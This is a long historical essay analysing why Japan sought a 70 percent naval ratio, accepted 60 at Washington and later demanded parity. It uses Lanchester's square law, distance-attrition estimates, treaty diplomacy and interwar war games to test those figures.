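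Naval history did not clearly support a figure of 50 percent. The U.S. Naval Institute (1937) published a tally of 99 sea battles, of which the attacker won 80. In the 78 battles with reliable numbers, the weaker fleet won 43 and the stronger one 35. This doesn't refute the rule, because the tally seems to count as the attacker whichever side took the initiative once the fleets met. A Japanese fleet that struck the Americans near the Marianas would have been the attacker by that definition. Weaker fleets also tend to avoid battles they expect to lose, so the battles they fight are an unusual sample. Numbers seem to matter more over a whole war. Tangredi argues in *Bigger Fleets Win* that the larger fleet nearly always prevails when the two sides are about equally competent.

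### The square law

Both rules describe the odds at the start of a battle. In the years before the First World War, several naval officers and engineers worked out how such odds would affect the outcome. The best known, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, published his square law in 1914. MacKay and colleagues explain that others reached the same result independently in the United States, Russia and France. An American officer, J. V. Chase, set it out in a secret paper in 1902, and Fiske published tables to the same effect in 1905.

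Suppose two ships fight one, and all three are identical. The single ship receives twice as much fire as it would in a duel. Its fire, split between two targets, does half as much harm to each. The single ship therefore loses its strength four times as fast as either opponent, although it is outnumbered only two to one.

The general case works in the same way. Let A and B be the numbers of ships in two fleets, and let every ship destroy k enemy ships per minute. Each fleet then loses ships in proportion to the size of the other:

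dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

As the fleets fight, A² changes at the rate of 2A × dA/dt, which is −2kAB, and B² changes at the rate of 2B × dB/dt, which is also −2kAB. Both squares shrink at the same rate, so A² − B² stays the same throughout the battle. If the fleets fight until B is gone, the number of survivors in A is the square root of A² − B², using the numbers each side started with.

Under the square law, a fleet of 100 that lost nothing on the way would beat a fleet of 60 and have 80 left. If it lost 30 on the way, it would fight with 70 against 60 and win with about 36 left (the square root of 70² − 60²), about half of what it brought to the battle. Against a Japanese fleet of 70, it would draw, and both fleets would be destroyed. The next table gives the results for other distances from Hawaii. These results illustrate the American distance rule and the square law, and neither navy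 is known to have made such estimates.

| Distance and method | American strength on arrival | Against a Japanese fleet of 60 | Against a Japanese fleet of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 miles, subtracted | 70 | Americans win with 36 | Draw |
| 3,000 miles, compounded | 73 | Americans win with 41 | Americans win with 20 |
| 4,000 miles, subtracted | 60 | Draw | Japanese win with 36 |
| 4,000 miles, compounded | 66 | Americans win with 27 | Japanese win with 24 |
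| 4,800 miles (Manila), subtracted | 52 | Japanese win with 30 | Japanese win with 47 |
| 4,800 miles (Manila), compounded | 60 | Americans win with 6 | Japanese win with 36 |

Small differences at the start become large ones at the end, which is why staffs argued so hard over ten percentage points and why the law cannot reliably forecast a result from rough inputs. The choice between subtracting and compounding, which American officers never settled, can by itself turn a draw at 3,000 miles into a clear American win.

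The table treats a 30 percent loss of effectiveness as if 30 of every 100 ships had disappeared. That is correct if each ship both hits 30 percent less hard and can absorb 30 percent less damage. If the voyage weakened only the gunnery, the Americans would still have 100 ships, each as tough as before but firing at 70 percent. Under the square law, a fleet's fighting strength is the quality of each ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships, so the American strength would be 0.7 × 100², or 7,000. A Japanese fleet of 70 would have a strength of 4,900 and would lose. Japan would need 84 ships for a draw. Distance therefore helps a defender more if the voyage removes a share of the attacker's ships than if it reduces only their gunnery by the same share.

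Lanchester's result also requires that every ship can aim at any enemy ship, and that ships shift their fire to a new target as soon as the current one sinks. At night or in mist, fleets may break up into separate duels between pairs of ships. The two sides then lose ships one for one, and a fleet of 70 has only 10 ships left after beating a fleet of 60.

The law also assumes a fight to the finish, which admirals could refuse. At Jutland, the largest naval battle of the First World War, 21 modern German capital ships met 37 British ones on 31 May 1916, a ratio of 57 percent. Under the square law, the British would have destroyed them all and had about 30 ships left. Instead, the Germans turned away and escaped in the dark. They lost one modern capital ship and one old battleship, while the British lost three battlecruisers. British officers still took the law seriously. Two weeks after the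 battle, their commander, Admiral John Jellicoe, wrote to Lanchester that his law had become famous in the fleet.

### Better ships and longer guns

The calculations so far count every ship as equal, though ships seldom were. The US Naval War College rated each ship by multiplying its "life", the number of heavy shell hits it could take, by its hitting power. Hitting power was the rate of fire, times the share of shots that hit, times the damage per hit. The rating changed with range, because shells fired from farther away fall more steeply and can pierce the deck, where the armour is thinner. In the early 1920s, Captain Joseph Reeves of the college compared the American and British fleets, which the treaty had just made equal in permitted tonnage. Zimm reports that Reeves's comparison rated the British fleet three to six times as strong at 24,000 to 30,000 yards, mostly because many American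 guns could not reach that far. Congress later paid to modify the turrets.

A navy held to 60 percent could therefore try to make up the difference with quality. If 70 American ships met 60 Japanese ships, each Japanese ship would have to be 17 percent better in both hitting power and endurance to fight to a draw, or 36 percent better in hitting power alone. Zimm lists intensive training, ships that were superior ton for ton, and attrition among the Japanese navy's responses to the treaty.

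A smaller fleet needs much better ships to make up for its numbers. In an example on NavWeaps, an enthusiasts' website on naval weapons, two battleships fight four. Each of the two does 50 percent more damage per hit and takes 50 percent more hits to sink, yet they lose, and the larger side finishes with almost three ships' worth of strength. At a ratio of 50 percent, each ship in the smaller fleet would have to be twice as good in both respects to match the larger fleet.

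Longer range helped more. In another of the site's examples, two otherwise identical fleets of four battleships each meet, but one can open fire ten minutes before the other. It sinks all four opponents and ends with the equivalent of two and a half ships. Japanese designers pursued this advantage by giving their ships guns and torpedoes that could outrange American ones. The advantage would last only while visibility was good and the enemy could not close the distance.

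Japan relied on attrition to close the remaining gap. If the Americans reached the western Pacific with 70, then lost a tenth of that strength and a tenth of the remainder to Japanese attacks, they would have about 57 left against Japan's 60. On paper, the planned attrition was just enough to make up for the lower ratio. But the American figure of 70 already included some allowance for attacks on the way, so this calculation counts part of the damage twice. It also depends on submarines and aircraft finding the fleet and striking it in time, which Japanese exercises later put in doubt.

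### Meeting the American fleet in halves

Another way to derive the 70 percent ratio doesn't assume a distance penalty. Suppose the Americans have 10 ships, but Japan can catch them in two groups of 5 and fight one group at a time.

A Japanese fleet of 7 wins the first battle and has the square root of 49 − 25, or about 4.9, ships left. It then meets the second American group on almost equal terms and loses, with one American ship surviving. A fleet of 6 has only about 3.3 ships left after the first battle and loses the second badly, with 3.7 American ships surviving. For Japan to draw, the square of its fleet must equal 25 + 25, so it needs 7.07 ships, or 71 percent of the American total.

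The result matches the Japanese figure, but no known scholarly history shows that Japanese planners used this calculation. They could have read Fiske's tables in 1905, two years before the guideline, but Asada derives the figure from the 50 percent rule. MacKay and colleagues document the same idea in the German navy, which hoped to cut off and destroy part of the larger British fleet and then fight the rest on equal or better terms.

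Japan had also beaten Russia in much this way. Its fleet fought the Russian squadron based at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, in 1904, and met the Baltic Fleet only in May 1905, after the Port Arthur squadron was gone. Japan lost two of its six battleships to mines in between, but it had several months to repair the others. Repairs reduce the number of ships needed for a draw. If Japanese dockyards could restore half of the strength lost in the first battle before the second began, 6.25 ships would be enough instead of 7.07.

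The way the Americans divide matters just as much. Japan would need 7.6 ships if they came in groups of 7 and 3, and all 10 if they stayed together. If they came in three equal groups, it would need only 5.8, and the treaty's 60 percent fleet would win. American planners understood the danger, and War Plan Orange had the fleet assemble in the eastern Pacific before it crossed. The advantage of fighting the groups separately also depends on the square law. In one-for-one duels against two groups of 5, a fleet of 7 would beat the first with 2 ships left and then lose to the second, so splitting the Americans would gain Japan nothing.

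The calculation for an enemy split into two halves assumes that each half arrives at full strength. If each also lost 30 percent of its strength on the voyage, Japan would face two groups of 3.5 and need only 4.95 ships for a draw, or about 50 percent of the enemy's original fleet. A planner could reach roughly 70 percent from the 50 percent rule, from a voyage of 3,000 miles or from a divided enemy. But a planner who assumed that the enemy would be both weakened and divided would have had to ask for much less.

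## Why Japan sought 70 percent, accepted 60 and later claimed parity

The case that 60 percent was enough for Japan depended on four assumptions: that Japan needed only to defend its home waters, that an attacker needed a clear superiority to win there, that the tonnage of capital ships measured a navy's strength, and that distance would keep weakening an American fleet as much as it did in 1922. Officers and officials in both countries criticized each assumption.

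### The assumptions behind 60 percent

Japanese officers wanted "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense", as Asada quotes in *From Washington to London*, but their 1918 war plan required more than that. Japan would first capture the American base on Luzon, the main island of the Philippines, and only then send its fleet to meet the Americans. The waters Japan meant to hold therefore stretched at least 1,750 miles from Yokohama, and a Japanese fleet off Manila would itself be some distance from its docks.

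Both navies believed that an attacker needed about three ships to the defender's two. But the attacker could choose when to attack. Most of the Japanese naval staff expected the loss of the Philippines to anger the American public so much that the American fleet would have to sail at once. Other officers asked what would happen if it waited. If the war began with 100 American ships and 70 Japanese, and over two years the Americans added 50 and the Japanese 10, the ratio would fall to 53 percent before the main battle, well below the two-thirds that Japan needed to defend itself under the three-to-two rule.

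The American proposal of 1921 measured naval strength by capital ship tonnage, but the US Navy's General Board thought sea power depended on more than ships. In *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a lecture on the navy's part in arms limitation, Braisted (1991) reports the Board's view that equal fleets would still leave Britain ahead of the United States. Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could turn into cruisers.

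Officers also disagreed about how to compare guns. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's main authority on arms limitation, rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because the smaller gun fired faster and did as well at normal battle ranges. A Japanese staff study of 1929 gave the 8-inch gun twice the firepower of the 6-inch. Ten 6-inch guns were therefore worth nearly ten 8-inch guns by Jones's estimate and five by the Japanese one. This gap mattered far more than the difference between 60 and 70 percent.

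The effect of distance could change as well. The treaty's ban on new bases lengthened the American fleet's voyage, but it did not cover Hawaii. An American naval critic, in an article reprinted by Teaching American History as *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), noted that neither Hawaii nor San Francisco yet had adequate facilities for the battle fleet. Yokohama is about 4,500 nautical miles from San Francisco and 3,400 from Hawaii. Under the American rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 percent of its strength per 1,000 miles, a fleet of 100 would reach Japan with a strength of 55 from San Francisco or 66 from Hawaii. By finishing a dockyard at Hawaii, the United States could therefore raise the ratio Japan needed for equal strength off its own coast by 11 percentage points without building more ships.

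Ships were also gaining range. The Japanese study of 1929 warned that new long-range cruisers could link America's scattered outposts, so that the Pacific had been "seemingly reduced to an American lake". In 1925 the commander of the American fleet took 56 ships, including 12 battleships, to Australia and New Zealand, and Japanese officers saw the cruise as a rehearsal for an attack. But it took place in peacetime, so it showed that the fleet could cover the distance but did not test whether it could fight on arrival.

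The critic of 1922 thought that distance mattered even more than the rule of thumb implied. He argued that without a base in the Far East, the American battle fleet would be powerless beyond about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, however large it was. If he was right, even a 40 percent ratio would have kept Japan safe from that fleet.

### The dispute of 1921

Before the conference, the General Board told the American government that the United States needed a navy equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. Yet it proposed a million tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, which gave Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage rather than 50. Secretary of State Hughes cut these totals by about half and kept the proportions.

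Japan cited its geography in asking for more. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, said in a press statement that Japan's position entitled it to slightly more than 60 percent in general tonnage, and that it might even want to come close to the larger navies in ships of a "strictly defensive character". He did not explain how that position led to any particular figure.

Hughes replied through the American ambassador in Tokyo, in a telegram the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that the United States had based the ratio on the existing fleets, including the work already done on unfinished ships, rather than picking one for Japan. By his account, this made the ratio "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and he had offered 10:6 to be generous. He argued that giving Japan more because of its national needs would restart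 the building race.

Hughes's standard was practical because both sides could count ships, while neither could check the other's stated needs, which each had reason to exaggerate. But the standard was not neutral, because counting unfinished ships helped the United States, which was building the most, and a count on another date would have given a different ratio. Existing tonnages also could not show whether a fleet half the size of the American one would be too small to defend Japan or more than large enough, which was Japan's question.

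American codebreakers helped Hughes hold his position. Herbert Yardley's bureau in New York had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference, and the U.S. Army credits his team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. According to the National Security Agency, Hughes's side learned from them that Japan would settle for less capital ship tonnage than its negotiators were asking for. The telegrams revealed the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept, which was not necessarily the lowest that would keep Japan safe, because a government may accept less than it thinks it needs if it expects to do worse without an agreement.

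By then Japan's civilian leaders had taken over the decision from the navy. In December the foreign minister, Uchida Kōsai, told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, that the delegation would settle the ratio as part of a wider agreement on the Pacific. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported Uchida's view that the decision should rest on "grounds broader than mere percentages". The council's members understood that Japan would not insist on 70 percent, and they did not discuss it.

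Japan did win one change to the fleets, keeping the new battleship *Mutsu*, partly paid for by public subscription, and scrapping the much smaller *Settsu* instead. The American and British substitutions followed from this. The critic of 1922 believed that Japan had argued over 60 and 70 percent mainly to save the *Mutsu* and to hide its real aim, the ban on American bases. His suspicion partly fits Katō Tomosaburō, who thought the bases mattered more than the exact ratio, but not the officers under him, for whom 70 percent had been doctrine since 1907.

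### The two Katōs

A committee of the Japanese navy resolved in July 1921 that Japan "absolutely" required at least 70 percent. Katō Tomosaburō ignored the resolution. He had designed the programme to build eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which the treaty would end, and he knew that Japan could not pay for it. In February 1919 he had told a budget committee of the Japanese parliament that Japan could not compete with the United States. The critic of 1922 put Japan's naval spending at nearly half of national revenue, against less than a tenth of federal revenue in the United States.

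Katō Tomosaburō therefore compared 60 percent with the ratio Japan could expect after several more years of building, which was probably well below 60. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw mutual limits as a way to shrink the American fleet and the threat it posed. He also believed that any future war would be long and that industry and trade would decide it, so he saw avoiding war with America through diplomacy as the essence of national defence.

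His naval expert, Katō Kanji, who was no relation, started from the same fact, America's industrial strength, but concluded that Japan needed more ships. He argued that the United States could manage with a modest peacetime fleet because its factories could switch quickly to war production once fighting began. Japan could not do the same, so it had to win an early battle with the ships it already had. He also argued that national honour entitled Japan, as a sovereign nation, to a ratio of 10:10, so asking for only 70 percent was already a concession.

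He was right that the Americans could outbuild Japan during a war, but they could also do so before one. If Japan had refused the treaty, it would probably have faced a race against an economy that could build faster, rather than securing a fleet at 70 percent. His case was strong only if the Americans would decline to race, and their shipyards were already full in 1921.

Katō Tomosaburō overruled Katō Kanji, who went behind his chief's back and cabled his dissent to the naval staff in Tokyo. But Tomosaburō had already secured the support of the government and of Admiral Tōgō, the victor of Tsushima. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, witnesses saw Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

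### Similar estimates and opposite demands

The advantage in the western Pacific shifted from the United States to Japan at a ratio between 60 and 70 percent. The next table applies the American distance rule to both fleets, with Hawaii and Yokohama as their main bases. Neither navy is known to have made this calculation, and it covers only capital ships.

| Place of battle | American fleet of 100 | Japanese fleet of 60 | Japanese fleet of 70 | Japanese fleet of 100 |
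|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Yokohama | 66 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Off Guam | 67 | 52 | 61 | 87 |
| Off Manila | 52 | 50 | 58 | 83 |
| Off Hawaii | 100 | 40 | 46 | 66 |

The American fleet is slightly stronger off Yokohama and Manila if Japan has 60 percent of American strength, and the Japanese fleet is slightly stronger if Japan has 70 percent. The fleets are equal off Manila when Japan has 63 percent, and off Yokohama when it has 66. If the losses compound, these figures rise to about 73 and 70 percent. A planner could not have known whether a given ratio was above or below the point of equality, but both navies could see that it was close.

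The two governments could therefore agree on the facts and still want opposite results. Hilary Jones told the Japanese in 1927 that 50 percent would practically give Japan parity in its home waters, so 60 was already generous, and that the United States would not allow Japan superiority in the western Pacific. Jones's estimate implies that the American fleet would lose half its strength on the way. The distance rule gives that result at 5,000 miles, slightly more than the distance from Hawaii to Manila.

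No ratio could give both countries enough as long as the United States had to be able to relieve Manila and Japan had to be able to prevent it. If each had needed only to protect its own coast, a wide range of ratios would have been enough for both. By the figures in the table, Japan would be at least as strong as an American fleet off Yokohama from 66 percent upward, and the Americans would remain stronger off Hawaii until Japan had about 150 percent. Either 70 percent or parity would therefore have been enough for both countries' home defence.

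The 60 percent ratio fell just short of this range if the American fleet had a full base at Hawaii, and within it if the fleet still depended on San Francisco. The ratio may therefore have been enough for Japan in 1922 but somewhat too low once the Americans had developed Pearl Harbor. Submarines and land-based aircraft would have added to Japan's strength near home, but both the calculation and the ratio exclude them.

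### From Geneva to London

After 1922 the argument moved to the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the Washington treaty had left out of the ratio. Katō Kanji had become vice-chief of the naval staff in 1922, and Katō Tomosaburō died in August 1923. The revised defence policy of 1923 described a clash with the United States as inevitable. That year a navy committee suggested opening the next conference with a demand for parity and settling for 80 percent, which suggests that some of the navy's planners chose their figures partly for bargaining. Other officers insisted on the traditional 70 percent.

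At the 1927 Geneva naval conference, the Japanese delegates treated 70 percent as a guide for negotiation, not a strict requirement. They worked out a compromise with the British that would give Japan 65 percent in cruisers and destroyers, with equal submarine fleets of 60,000 tons. Although this came to 68.7 percent overall, the vice-minister of the navy, Ōsumi Mineo, ordered them to withdraw it. The Americans disliked it too, because they thought 65 percent would gravely endanger their position in the western Pacific. The conference then broke down because the British and Americans quarreled over cruisers.

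In 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō reviewed the policy as a whole. In its confidential report, the committee described the Washington treaty as "on the whole advantageous" to Japan because it held much richer countries to a 10:10:6 ratio in capital ships. But the committee considered a 70 percent ratio in other types of warship necessary for Japan's existence. It argued that Japan had accepted 60 percent in battleships only in return for the limits on bases.

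The navy wanted 78,000 tons of submarines, regardless of how many the Americans had. Submarines did not fight other submarines, and in the plan of attrition their target was the American battle fleet. The navy therefore treated enough cruisers as a ratio and enough submarines as a fixed amount, though that amount still depended on the size of the fleet the submarines had to attack.

Japan took three demands to the London conference of 1930: 70 percent of American tonnage in the unlimited types taken together, 70 percent in heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, and the 78,000 tons of submarines. The compromise that Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo reached in March gave it the following:

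| Type of ship | Japan's demand | Terms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All the types together | 70 percent | 69.75 percent |
| Heavy cruisers | 70 percent | 60 percent |
| Light cruisers and destroyers | no separate demand | 70 percent |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | parity, at about 52,500 tons |

Japan got a better ratio in submarines than in any other category, but it received only two-thirds of what it thought it needed.

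British codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams at this conference, as the Americans had done in 1921. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* prints a message of 14 March in which the delegates urged Tokyo to consider the terms. They wrote that the Americans had "practically recognised" a collective 70 percent, and they expected Japan to keep 70 percent or more in heavy cruisers until the next conference, since the 60 percent ratio would not take full effect before then. Katō Kanji, now chief of the naval staff, pointed out that Japan already had more than 80 percent of American strength in these ships, so he saw the treaty as a loss, even if a gradual one.

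The historian Peter Mauch, in a commentary printed with the telegrams, traces the dispute to different ideas of what the navy was for. Officers who supported the treaties thought it was meant to deter an American attack, and doubted that even 70 percent would win a war against American industry. Katō Kanji's followers believed its purpose was to fight the Americans. Admiral Suzuki Kantarō, who supported the treaty, said that "only the mediocre could clamour for 70 percent or nothing".

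The cabinet accepted the terms on 1 April, and Japan signed the treaty three weeks later. Katō Kanji tried to appeal to the emperor to block it. The navy then claimed that the government had violated the emperor's supreme command of the armed forces by overriding his chief of staff. Opposition politicians and right-wing groups took up the charge, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The government still secured ratification in October. A shortfall of a quarter of a percentage point in the total cannot explain so much anger. The staff had a military reason to object, because heavy cruisers were important to the plan to wear down the American fleet, but the revolt was also about whether civilians could decide how much naval strength was enough.

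### The common upper limit

The Washington and London treaties were due to end in 1936, and Japan used the talks on replacing them to ask for equality. In September 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, told an American diplomat in Tokyo that Japan had no intention of building a navy as large as the British or American one. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* records Hirota's hope that each country would eventually keep only enough ships to prevent successful attacks on its coast. In October Japan's delegates in London nevertheless proposed a single upper limit on naval strength for the United States, Britain and Japan. In December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

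Ōsumi, who had rejected 65 percent in 1927, was now navy minister. He explained the proposal to the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones (1935) in *What Japan Wants in Naval Treaty*. He said the three navies should agree on the lowest possible ceiling and abolish or drastically cut the ships with the greatest offensive power, "so as to render defence effective and offence difficult". Japan expected to scrap many of its own ships. Its delegates in London described its aim as "a state of nonaggression and nonmenace".

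Japan had a serious argument for the proposal. With Japan at 60 percent, the United States had more than the three-to-two superiority that both navies thought an attacker needed, while Japan had far less. The treaty ratio therefore left the United States able to threaten Japan's home waters, whereas with equal fleets neither country could threaten the other's. Ōsumi added that fleets had become more mobile, so the ocean protected Japan less than it had in 1922. The Japanese recognised that some countries were more vulnerable than others, and would have allowed small adjustments below the ceiling to reflect this.

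They also objected to inferiority itself. Admiral Nagano Osami, who led the delegation at the formal conference in December 1935, argued that no navy could safely be smaller than any other, as the Waikato Times' *Naval Conference* (1935) reported. In November 1934 the British had tested how much of the demand was about prestige by suggesting a treaty whose preamble would recognise every country's equal sovereign rights while keeping programmes at existing levels. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* describes this as a face-saving formula. Japan kept asking for a common limit, so recognition without more ships was evidently not enough.

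Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, answered on 15 January 1936 that "equal armaments do not insure equal security." His telegram *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* contains the text. He argued that equal security could only mean that each country was superior in its own waters, which depended on distance, coastlines, fortifications, aircraft and outlying possessions as well as ships. With an equal navy, a country already protected by geography would have far more than it needed for defence. He denied that anyone could divide warships into offensive and defensive types, since that depended on how a navy used them. He proposed reducing all the fleets proportionally, which would have kept the ratios.

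Lord Monsell, the British navy minister, added that a country with worldwide responsibilities had to spread its ships along its sea routes, while a country like Japan could keep its whole fleet near home. A common ceiling would also invite small naval powers to build up to it. British observers quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *Impasse Reached* noticed that Japan had left submarines off its list of offensive ships. The Japanese navy planned to send those submarines far into the Pacific.

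Davis was right that equal fleets would not give equal security. Under the distance rule, a Japanese fleet at parity would have a strength of 100 off Yokohama against 66 for the American fleet, and 83 against 52 off Manila. Japan needed parity to defend its coast only if crossing the Pacific no longer weakened a fleet. Longer-ranged ships had reduced the penalty, but Ōsumi offered no evidence that it had disappeared. Gareth Jones asked him why Japan needed a navy as big as America's if it was an easy country to defend, as a newspaper had quoted Admiral Suetsugu as saying. Ōsumi declined to comment on a newspaper story. When Jones asked about the cost, Ōsumi answered that a minimum of defence power was "something absolute", which is hard to reconcile with a demand to match whatever two other navies had.

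Davis was less convincing when he said that the existing ratios already made security as nearly equal as was humanly possible. By his own definition, Japan had to be superior in its own waters, but at 60 percent its battle fleet would have been slightly weaker there than an American fleet from Hawaii. He gave no figures to show that aircraft, submarines and coastal defences made up the difference. Parity would not have endangered the American coast either, since a Japanese fleet with a strength of 100 would have had only 66 on reaching Hawaii. The United States stood to lose its ability to defend the Philippines and to influence events in China, both of which were covered by Davis's list of "outlying possessions" and "responsibilities".

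Cutting offensive ships was the better half of the Japanese proposal, but it did not require equal numbers. If battleships and aircraft carriers made it possible to attack across an ocean, the three countries could have reduced them while keeping Japan's ratio at 60 percent, raising it to 70 or granting parity. A lower ceiling with a 70 percent ratio would have addressed Japan's fear of an American attack more directly than equality did. Neither side was free to explore this option, because Japan's delegates had instructions to insist on the common limit and Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, had told Davis not to accept parity or any increase in Japan's ratio. The Japanese withdrew from the conference on the day Davis replied.

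### Home defence or China

The Japanese army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan had since announced its departure from the League of Nations. Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, believed that the navy wanted parity to protect further expansion. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he wrote that many Japanese had in mind a "Pax Japonica", meaning commercial and perhaps political control of East Asia. He noticed a contradiction in the public campaign, in which the navy and the press insisted that Japan could not defend its shores with less than parity, while the press also boasted that the Japanese fleet could already beat the American one.

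Grew was arguing for a larger American navy, and he judged Japan's aims partly by what its extremists said. But the Japanese navy's own papers from before the demand for parity support his reading. The Nomura committee of 1928, which Katō Kanji's opponents dominated, described the fleet as a "silent power" that would deter the United States from obstructing Japanese policy in China. In 1930 Katō told the prime minister and foreign minister that only Japan's armament, and America's lack of offensive strength, kept the Americans from imposing their will there. Both factions counted the freedom to act on the Asian mainland without American interference as part of "defence".

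The talks of 1934 came close to testing this. Hirota had hinted at a non-aggression pact, and the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, asked whether Japan would give full assurances about China's independence and its openness to foreign trade. Washington wanted China itself to be a party. If Japan had feared only an attack on its home islands, such a pact could have offered some of the security it sought from ships, in return for restraint in China. Japan did not accept those terms. When Davis said in 1936 that the signatories of the naval treaties already lived in a state of non-aggression, his statement did not cover China, which was not a signatory.

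Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the navy behaved rationally, since its duty was to oppose limits that endangered the country. He blames a political system that let the navy's judgement override diplomacy. This explains why nobody stopped the demand better than it explains why the demand rose from 70 percent to 100. The distance rule gives some support to 70 percent as a requirement for home defence, which the American insistence on 60 left in doubt, but it gives no support to parity. A navy that also had to shield conquests in China, and perhaps later ones farther south, needed to keep the Americans out of a much larger area, and its needs grew with each conquest.

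Grew expected Japan to give way once the Americans had built up to their treaty limits, because he could not see how Japan could afford a race. Instead, Japan let the treaties lapse at the end of 1936. After that, the ratio depended on what each country could build, and Katō Tomosaburō had said Japan would lose that competition.

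## How the estimates fared in war games and in the Pacific War

Hughes took the 60 percent ratio from a count of ships, and the Japanese navy took 70 percent from a rule of thumb, so neither was a measured threshold. The two navies then had nearly twenty years to check these figures. Both played out the expected campaign in war games, and the Americans also calculated how fast the two lines of battleships would destroy each other.

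### The advance on Manila as a game

At the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, officers played both sides of imaginary wars on charts and on a tiled floor. In the Hoover Institution webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), the historian Norman Friedman explains that the college's biggest game followed the war plan of the time. Until 1933 that plan was the "through ticket to Manila", in which the fleet would sail straight for the Philippines.

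Captain Wilbur Van Auken analysed the 1933 game in the Naval War College's *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933). The American fleet had to cross from Hawaii to the southern Philippines and set up a base there, about 7,000 miles from home. In earlier games, slow supply ships had held the fleet to 11 knots or less, which made it an easy target for submarines. The staff therefore gave it supply ships that could make 14 knots. Ernest King, who commanded the US Navy in the Second World War, led the American side. He agreed to use someone else's plan because his own would not have made an interesting game.

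Japanese submarines saw the American fleet leave Hawaii on 30 November but lost track of it by nightfall, and a change of course hid it for a week. The Japanese side found it again on 8 December and attacked it with cruisers and destroyers on two nights. The Americans lost a carrier and more than 30 destroyers. Three of their battleships sank or could no longer make 10 knots, and 15 cruisers were sunk, disabled or badly damaged. Japan lost 14 cruisers and nearly three-quarters of its destroyers. Both commanders still thought they had the stronger fleet.

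Van Auken thought the Americans were in serious trouble whichever side was stronger. They were more than 3,200 miles from Pearl Harbor, so any ship with a hole below the waterline would probably sink before it reached a dock. The extra speed had not helped, because the losses were about the same as in the games the college had played since 1927.

Van Auken also doubted that so large a fleet could sail. The game gave King the entire US Navy, but Van Auken expected the government to keep at least half of it in the Caribbean, at the Panama Canal, on the west coast and at Hawaii. Holding back those ships would have weakened the fleet more than the distance. If the Americans had 100 ships and could send only 50, they would be weaker than a Japanese fleet of 60 before they left port. By the rule that a fleet loses 10 percent of its strength per 1,000 miles, their strength would fall to 35 after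 3,000 miles, and Japan could have matched them with 35 percent of the American total.

The game also helped Japan by assuming that its commander could direct his scouts accurately from 4,000 miles away. Van Auken thought that with poorer Japanese communications the American fleet would quite probably have reached the western Pacific without a fight.

Friedman says that Van Auken's report went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer, who changed the war plan in response. The fleet would now advance step by step, taking islands and building bases on them. Friedman describes the 1933 game as another American victory with excessive losses, although Van Auken's report left the winner undecided. The game probably settled an old argument. Zimm writes that games had generally shown that a direct advance could end in disaster, and that by 1934 the officers who wanted a slower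 crossing had won.

The new plan made the ratio of ships at the start of the war less important and the speed at which each country could build more important. Under the American rule, a fleet with a full base every 1,000 miles never loses more than 10 percent of its strength to distance, but building the bases takes years, and both countries add ships in the meantime. The plan also gave up on relieving Manila, which Van Auken did not expect to hold out for more than two weeks.

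### Japan's attempts to find the fleet

The Japanese navy's plan to wear down the approaching American fleet did badly in its own war games. According to Zimm, the Japanese side never found the Americans and predicted their route quickly and precisely enough to concentrate its submarines and light forces against them. Zimm cites no records of individual games, but Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the fleet commander, made a similar complaint in a paper he sent to the navy minister in January 1941, which Major (2022) describes in *Ghosts of Tsushima or Kobayashi Maru?*. Yamamoto wrote that the navy had never won a convincing victory in games of the decisive battle, and that it usually stopped the games when its forces seemed likely to be gradually whittled away.

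The plan depended on scouting, which a ratio of ships does not measure. On paper, the planned attacks turned a battle of 60 against 70 into one of 60 against 57, but only if the scouts found the Americans in time. If the scouts had an even chance of doing so, a 60 percent ratio would be enough about half the time.

The American game of 1933 supports both the hope and the doubt. The Japanese side lost track of the American fleet for a week, then crippled it in two nights. Each navy's games made its own task look harder than its doctrine suggested, so we cannot infer from them which side would have won.

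### Fighting Strength

The war college rated individual ships by multiplying life by hitting power, and it also used these ratings to compare whole battle lines. It called this measure Fighting Strength. Zimm used the college's tables from 1934 to 1936 to reconstruct what the method would have shown American officers about a battle with Japan.

The fifteen American battleships had a total life of 255.6 hits from 14-inch shells and carried 160 heavy guns. The ten Japanese ships had a total life of 150.6 hits and carried 96 guns. Japan therefore had 59 percent of the American fleet's life and 60 percent of its guns, almost exactly the treaty ratio.

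To compare their fire, Zimm followed the college's practice of pairing the strongest ships on each side, then the next strongest, and so on. Since the Americans had five more ships, five of the Japanese ships had to divide their fire between two targets. For each pair, the tables gave the damage to expect in three minutes at a given range. Zimm added up the damage to each line and divided it by that line's total life to get the share of its strength it would lose. He then divided the Japanese share by the American one. A result of 2 means the Japanese line was losing its strength twice as fast as the American line.

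| American battle line | At the ranges the Americans preferred | At long range |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty fleet | about 4 | about 2 |
| April 1942, after the losses at Pearl Harbor | about 2 | above 1 |
| April 1942, with 30 percent less hitting power | just over 1.5 | about 1 |

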